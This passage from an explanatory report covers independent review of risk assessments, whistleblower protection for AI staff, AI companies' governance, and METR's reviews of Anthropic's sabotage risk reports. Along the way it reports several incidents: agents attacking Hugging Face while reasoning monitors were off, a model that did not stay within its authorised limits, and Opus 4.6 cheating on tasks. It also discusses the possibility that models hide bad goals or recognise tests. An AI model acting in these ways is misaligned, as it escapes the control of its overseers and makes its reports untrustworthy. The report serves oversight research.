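Random assignment, pooled payment, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy all applied to every plant in the new system, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but the timing gives some evidence about pay for accuracy. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, so the other changes must have had some effect. Their readings then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, with no similar rise under the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but accuracy pay is the most likely explanation.

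Repeat measurements probably mattered too, though the evidence is tentative. Near the end of the experiment, firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there as well. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because firms with plants in both groups had the extra income and still reported less honestly under the old system.

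Each part also closes a loophole left by the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors known to be lenient will get more work, even if the fee comes from a pool. If the plant can't choose but nobody checks the readings, it can pay the auditor privately for a good report. If the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests, even a randomly assigned auditor may invent the results. A regulator who copies only the cheapest part of the package should therefore expect a much smaller effect.

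Credit ratings provide some separate evidence about the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might get to know the college staff who checked them and agree on figures. The audits were also fairly standard, and the researchers could assign auditors at random because dozens of firms had the necessary skills. By contrast, very few people outside Boeing could review its flight-control software without months of preparation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. The auditor would depend less on the client than under an ordinary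 contract, but would have more time to become friendly with its staff.

### Risks that nobody can measure twice

Random assignment and pooled payment could work for any kind of assessment with enough qualified reviewers, and some people have proposed pooled funding for auditors of AI companies. Repeat measurements and paying auditors for accuracy are harder to apply elsewhere. Anyone can take another sample from a factory's waste pipe ten days later. Pollution varies from day to day, but these differences tend to average out over hundreds of readings, and any remaining gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat readings reveals the auditors' bias.

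When a catastrophe is rare, there are no comparable cases to sample. As with the explosion at the chemical plant, years without an accident would not show which of two reviewers had the better estimate, so nobody could tell who deserved the accuracy bonus. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would not solve this, because each would gain by guessing the other's answer.

Parts of a safety assessment can still be checked as in Gujarat. An outside laboratory can repeat a random selection of the tests, and an inspector can ask a reviewer to explain a page of the report. Such a check could have revealed that QinetiQ had approved reports it had not read.

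Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman for testing monitors, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In a safety review, an organisation could plant errors in the draft and remove them afterwards. A reviewer who misses most of them has probably missed real ones too, but planted errors can't test whether a reviewer would recognise a danger nobody has thought of.

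## Protection for assessors with unwelcome findings

A reviewer who finds a real error still has to tell someone who may not want to hear it. A good reporting line gets her finding to the right person but does little to protect her afterwards. The organisation can dismiss her, move her to a project with no risks to assess, or exclude her. Her colleagues will notice and may keep their own doubts to themselves. The internal auditors who gave lower fraud ratings to the audit committee feared this kind of treatment, and so did many of the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA.

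The reviewer also has little to gain personally from reporting an unwelcome finding. If she is right and the organisation listens, the accident never happens and nobody can see that she prevented it, but everyone will know she caused the delay if she is wrong.

### Ways to protect a dissenter

The easiest protection to provide is a written dissent that a named person must answer in writing by a fixed date. A manager who has to give reasons can't let the objection lapse, and an investigator can later see who knew about it. NASA's formal dissent process works roughly like this, although the answer may come after the launch.

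A route to the board or a regulator helps an assessor whose superior is blocking her findings, but using it is dangerous if that superior can still dismiss her. According to a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him in 2024, on a pretext, for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied that those concerns led to his departure. The Basel principles recommend that boards approve the dismissal of banks' risk officers, and the same rule would reduce this danger for other assessors.

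Anonymous channels let people speak without risking retaliation. They work less well in a team of four, where the content of a message may identify its author. The recipient also needs a way to reply, because a first report rarely contains enough to act on.

The law is usually the last protection to help an assessor, because compensation or reinstatement comes long after the dismissal. Its main benefit may be that it makes a company's lawyers cautious before anyone is dismissed.

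### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Since 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a formal procedure for "differing professional opinions", which challenge positions the agency has already taken. Staff also have a lighter procedure, non-concurrence, for decisions that are not yet final. An employee asked to sign off on a draft can refuse and explain why, and the explanation stays in the file with management's reply.

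Suppose an engineer at the NRC thinks the agency has accepted a faulty calculation about a reactor's backup generators.

1. She normally raises it with her supervisor first. If that fails, she files a form that sets out the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind.
2. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies. Complaints about pay or promotion do not.
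3. A senior manager, usually the head of the office responsible for the issue, appoints a panel of people who did not work on the decision. One of them normally comes from a list that the engineer proposes.
4. The panel meets her and writes down her concerns, then investigates and reports to the head of the office.
5. The head of the office makes a decision and sends her the reasons in writing.
6. She can appeal, usually to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official. She can also ask the agency to publish the file.

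In the third and fourth steps, the dissenter helps choose the panel and define the question, which addresses two problems from the collider reviews. The fifth step is weaker because the head of the office may be judging a position the office itself took.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the agency's procedure for staff dissent in 2013. Geologists had found a new fault nearby, and he argued that the plant should therefore not run until its owner had shown that it met the earthquake requirements of its licence. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. By then he was teaching at the NRC's training centre in Tennessee. He did get a technical answer that outsiders could read and dispute, although the public first learned of his dissent from the Associated Press, which obtained it before the NRC released it.

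The agency has thousands of employees, but they file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. They may settle most disputes earlier, or they may be afraid to file. Many published cases end like Peck's, with the agency keeping its main position, although panels sometimes recommend changes. A low success rate is hard to interpret, because the agency may have been right in most of those cases.

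In 2018 the Office of Enforcement at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reprisal and its chilling effect on the agency's staff. Some employees who had raised differing views believed they had suffered for it. The study can't show how often managers retaliated, because it reported perceptions, and a missed promotion can have other causes. But the perception of reprisal can be enough to deter other engineers from filing differing views.

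### The law for AI staff

The engineer at the NRC also has protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that staff at AI companies have no federal equivalent. Private-sector protection mostly depends on reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and training a dangerous AI model may be legal.

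California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bans developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues, who want a stronger federal law, criticise this threshold because an employee who finds a weak monitoring system may not be able to tell whether it could contribute to 50 deaths or only five. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

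The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to breaches of the act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. If a worker is treated badly after reporting, the employer has to prove that the treatment had another cause. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

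The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay, and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration.

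| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors and former staff | Staff, contractors and former staff |
| Protected subjects | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI |
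| Protected recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and some colleagues who can deal with the problem | The employer and public authorities; the public in limited cases, such as imminent danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and others at the company who can deal with the problem |
| Main gaps | Contractors, smaller dangers, the press, outside evaluators | Dangers that break no rule | The press, outside evaluators |

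Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The Legal 500's article still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

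Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a Senate vote to start debating that bill failed in July, and debate still had not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Congress could also displace the state law before passing a federal one. A House bill on catastrophic risk would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft that bill came from had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on the final text.

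None of these laws gives an employee a general right to take a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR. This matters because AI companies have begun to give evaluators access, and they depend on staff to tell them where to look.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company in public or in private to be more careful. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

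The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. OpenAI fired all three about a week later.

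Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he shared a proposal on this subject with Greenblatt after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets.

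Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says, as Financial Express reported, that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. In her account, she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

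OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It also told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

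Both sides agree on the dismissals and on some use of Signal. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, the information they allegedly mishandled or any finding from its investigation. The researchers can't easily prove their innocence, partly because some of their messages have disappeared. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. That is fair as a defence against hackers, but such messages also destroy evidence that could clear the sender.

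The timing fits both accounts. A published story prompted the investigation, which gives OpenAI a motive other than silencing critics. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but happy that he was allowed to say so. But the investigation ended with the removal of three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which could explain why it has told the public so little, but not why it would withhold written reasons from the researchers, if their account is right.

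A court could order OpenAI to produce its evidence. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Warnings to superiors about a catastrophic risk could count as protected reports, but messages to METR or Greenblatt would not.

Whatever the reason for the firings, they may have made other staff more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from an interested witness, but the fear would be reasonable if staff don't know which conversations are allowed. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

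On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three employees had shared and with whom, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not compel him to answer. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

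The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements give less access than Altman promised in September.

### Keeping secrets and a record

AI companies have real secrets to protect. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The case has no reported connection to the three researchers. But a company can't let every employee decide alone which technical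 details to send to outsiders, even well-meaning ones.

A company can let assessors disclose their findings through a channel that records each disclosure. It would name the reviewers, who would sign confidentiality agreements, and give all staff a short list of subjects that are off limits. Staff could share anything not on the list, so they would not have to guess what is allowed. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

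The channel would store each message and document with its date and sender, and nobody could delete them. If an employee thought a detail they were forbidden to share was essential to a safety concern, a security officer would have a few days to approve the disclosure or refuse it in writing. The reviewer would learn of any refusal and could tell readers that something was missing. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's new assessors, has a similar right. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

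A complete record could also frighten people, because the company could see who had complained. Someone outside management should therefore hold the record, such as a law firm that answers to the board's independent directors. Managers investigating a leak would have to explain their suspicion before seeing the relevant messages, and an accused employee would have the right to see them too. Anyone who didn't trust these arrangements would still need an anonymous way to reach the regulator.

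A spy or an employee determined to talk to a journalist would avoid the channel. The channel would also not have settled the dispute over Wang, which concerned an email inbox. But if Korbak and Balesni had used such a channel for everything they sent to METR and Greenblatt, OpenAI could have pointed to the message that broke its rules, or the researchers could have shown that no message had.

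## How AI companies assess their own models

A safe way to report bad news helps only if someone who receives it can stop a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also leave much of that decision to people who run the business, but the bodies that check them differ from company to company.

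### From test to release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff who want to know whether a new model could break into well-protected computers first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests. They decide beforehand which scores suggest that the model has reached one of two danger levels. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

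The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has reached a danger level or needs deeper tests. If it has reached a danger level, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

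OpenAI's chief executive or delegate can decide without the review group, which has no power to "filibuster". The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who wants another term therefore depends on the person whose plans the group reviews. To avoid this kind of dependence, the Basel principles for banks give the board a say in appointing and dismissing the chief risk officer. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the reviewers have to consider disruption to the business before the decision-maker does.

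OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive details. An executive who overrules the group may then have to face colleagues who know.

OpenAI's framework has no rules on the assessors' pay, equity or dismissal. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promised that payments to outside assessors would never depend on their results. The framework contains no such promise to OpenAI's own staff, many of whom own shares that could lose value if a launch is late.

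It has also become less clear who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Writing the rules after the result

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

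It had not done so when it made the announcement, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have criticised OpenAI's change of corporate structure. OpenAI had paused some work on Astra in August and promised new safeguards and a revised framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

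A company that sets the standard after testing the model knows which standard the model can meet. This is a weakness even though OpenAI could fairly say that nobody can specify every safeguard for abilities that no model has yet had. Brookhaven's belated "asteroid test" had the same weakness.

The Safety Advisory Group's role also has limited legal backing. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow this document, but Not For Private Gain found that it omits the group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) had anticipated such concerns, writing that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices beyond what the law required. OpenAI is therefore freer to change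 those practices.

### What OpenAI's board committee can do

OpenAI is a company controlled by a nonprofit. When it took this form in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a condition that the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release.

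The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. Executives may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing the dates of the delays and the reasons for them.

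The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, so the members probably rely on the company for most of what they know. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit board who did not sit on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards that summer ran companies that were major OpenAI customers.

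The most important decisions before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 were about testing an unreleased model, so a power to halt releases may have been no help. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack began on 11 July. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not been running the monitors that read the agents' reasoning on those tests. It has not said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

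On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This would move the review to the stage where the Hugging Face problem began. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

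### Anthropic's officer and trustees

Anthropic's policy gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal role in decisions about model risk. Under the version in force in 2025, staff reported on what a model could do, and the officer and the chief executive decided whether it needed stronger safeguards and whether to proceed. The two executives told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need approval from either. The officer also received staff reports of breaches of the policy, except those about the officer, which went to the board.

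The 2025 policy did not specify who could appoint or dismiss the officer, or who set the officer's pay. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders. A founder is hard to intimidate and can reach anyone in the company, but also owns shares that rise in value when the company's models succeed.

The Trust is a small group of outsiders without a financial stake in Anthropic. It can appoint a majority of the company's board, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees' influence is strong but slow, because replacing directors takes longer than launching a model. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

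Since February 2026, Anthropic has assessed its models in periodic risk reports. Its policy no longer includes a general promise to pause when safeguards fall short. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

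The extra approval is useful because an argument from marginal risk is easy to abuse. Five companies could each release a dangerous model by arguing that the other four had already made the world dangerous. OpenAI's framework also allows weaker safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without adequate ones, but only if OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the competitor and finds no meaningful increase in overall risk.

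In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, which reduces management's control over who checks its work. The company also had to brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can comment publicly in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), though the company publishes that report.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, four months before the company tried to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two new models on 9 November and the start of its presentations to investors on 10 November. A finding that delayed the models would have been especially unwelcome that week, though the timing is not evidence that anyone softened an assessment.

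### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind tests whether its models are approaching "critical capability levels", at which they could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. If one reaches such a level, staff write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. The February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of internal councils that might approve the response. It had no rules on choosing between them, on taking a disagreement to the board of Alphabet (Google's parent company), or on the council members' pay, equity, appointment or dismissal.

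Google DeepMind later extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and models used only inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade the companies. The experts recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. One of the experts runs Encode, whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain report, so the two sets of criticism are not entirely independent.

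| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main internal reviewer | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and the officer, under the 2025 policy | A governance body, with no fixed choice of council |
| Power to overrule | Board, and its safety committee | Board, most of whose members the Trust can appoint | Unclear |
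| Who appoints the reviewer | Chief executive or delegate | No rule in the 2025 policy | No rule in the 2025 framework |

### An internal audit team

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines model used in banks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, he puts the people who build models and products in the first line, specialists in risk, security and compliance in the second, and internal auditors in the third. He argues that dividing these roles clearly would reveal risks that every team thinks another team is handling.

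*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* describes the third line of defence, internal audit, in detail. As in a bank, the auditors would report to the board. They would regularly examine how the company manages risk, and staff could bring concerns to them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, since it judges particular models and advises the chief executive. The company's Preparedness Framework provides for outside audits of security, but not for a team that tells the board whether the group's process works.

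Auditors could be useful without predicting a rare disaster. Before the Hugging Face attack, they could have picked ten of OpenAI's tests at random and checked whether the monitors were on. They could also have given the board committee's part-time members a source of information independent of the executives.

Schuett acknowledges that an audit team would cost money and slow work down, and that there is little empirical evidence for its benefits. The auditors would need enough technical skill to recognise a bad test. Unless the board controlled their pay and dismissal, they might also hesitate to alarm it, as the auditors did in the experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose.

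OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or another independent body assurance about how the company handles the most serious risks. It also calls for incentives that encourage unbiased assessment and discourage excessive risk-taking. But the code accepts an "equivalent" to an internal audit team, so signing it doesn't show that a company has one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending an independent audit at Google DeepMind and an auditing mechanism for Meta's safety framework.

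### The release OpenAI shelved

Internal tests sometimes stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

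This is good evidence that OpenAI's testers could find a serious fault and that its executives would give up a planned launch because of it. A company that only wanted reassurance could have released the model with a warning, or rerun the tests until it passed.

It is weaker evidence of independence, because caution was also in OpenAI's interest by then. Its agents had attacked another company in July, and politicians and regulators were investigating. A second public failure could have harmed OpenAI more than a delayed product. Outsiders would need to see a case in which reviewers and executives disagreed to learn whether the reviewers could stop a launch that the executives badly wanted. OpenAI's November account makes this harder to judge, because it describes decisions that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework gave the group a role in every covered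 release.

Shelving a release doesn't remove the danger of using the model inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, not court findings, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence in OpenAI's favour.

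### Disputed research at OpenAI and Meta

A company can also avoid bad news by not studying a subject or not publishing the results. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. It also reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left in recent months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

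OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the team's work, which included studying possible disruption. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research. Both accounts could be true, because a team can grow and still hold back an awkward paper. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than the unnamed sources, but it describes pressure on the team and does not show that anyone falsified a result.

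The accusations against Meta are more specific, though they concern virtual reality, not AI models. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had restricted research on children's safety and that its lawyers had limited what researchers could ask and record. In one interview in Germany, a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager had ordered the team to delete the evidence.

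Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law can require a company to delete data collected about children under 13 without a parent's consent. That law is a good reason to delete a child's personal details, but the team could still have recorded the finding without naming anyone.

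Meta's count of 180 approved studies doesn't show how many others its lawyers blocked or changed. Similarly, the size of OpenAI's team doesn't show which papers the company held back. AI companies could notify an outside body when they begin each internal safety study, as food companies must notify EFSA of theirs, and state the study's question and method. They could keep trade secrets and personal details private, but would have to explain why a study ended without a result.

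## Outside review of AI companies' risk reports

A risk report is an AI company's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Since 2025, Anthropic has shown METR unpublished evidence behind some of its reports and let METR publish criticism of them. METR agreed with the main conclusion of each report it reviewed, but in May 2026 it found one report's evidence too weak to support that conclusion.

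### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly do safety research badly, or plant harmful examples in its successor's training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

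METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team both reviewed the report. The internal reviewers probably had better access. Anthropic said in its next sabotage report that this team and other technical staff could read the passages it cut from the public version. As employees, the internal reviewers could also question the people who trained the models. But Anthropic pays them, and it removed confidential parts of their review before publication.

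According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of danger. METR saw the internal draft near the start of its own work, so the two reviews were not fully separate.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions, and a model punished for revealing them may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had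 misunderstood each other about this and that only METR's questions had revealed the problem.

METR wanted to check the other answers in private interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that not mentioning a bad motive might be a simple task, which a model could learn to do by habit without writing out any reasoning. Such a model might also recognise a safety test and behave well during it. METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was very low.

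An earlier draft of METR's review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version had three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. The revisions improved the report, but the published review covered the corrected version and so gave readers less information about the quality of the original.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

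METR handled revisions differently in 2026, when it published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the original on 11 February and the revision on 3 March. METR (2026) advised readers to use the review of the original.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It raised two major objections. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly with artificial scenarios, and had not examined in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own.

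METR had other reasons to think the tests might miss something. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five by its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

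Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and revised the report, which led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of bad goals. METR still had two other objections, both major, when it reviewed the revised version, and it remained uncertain about the model's ability to hide bad goals.

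Some of Anthropic's answers raised new doubts. It told METR privately that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

### A weak argument for a low risk

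Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed the section on automated research, which considers whether a model could replace human researchers and speed up dangerous work. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

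Opus 4.6 had already done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

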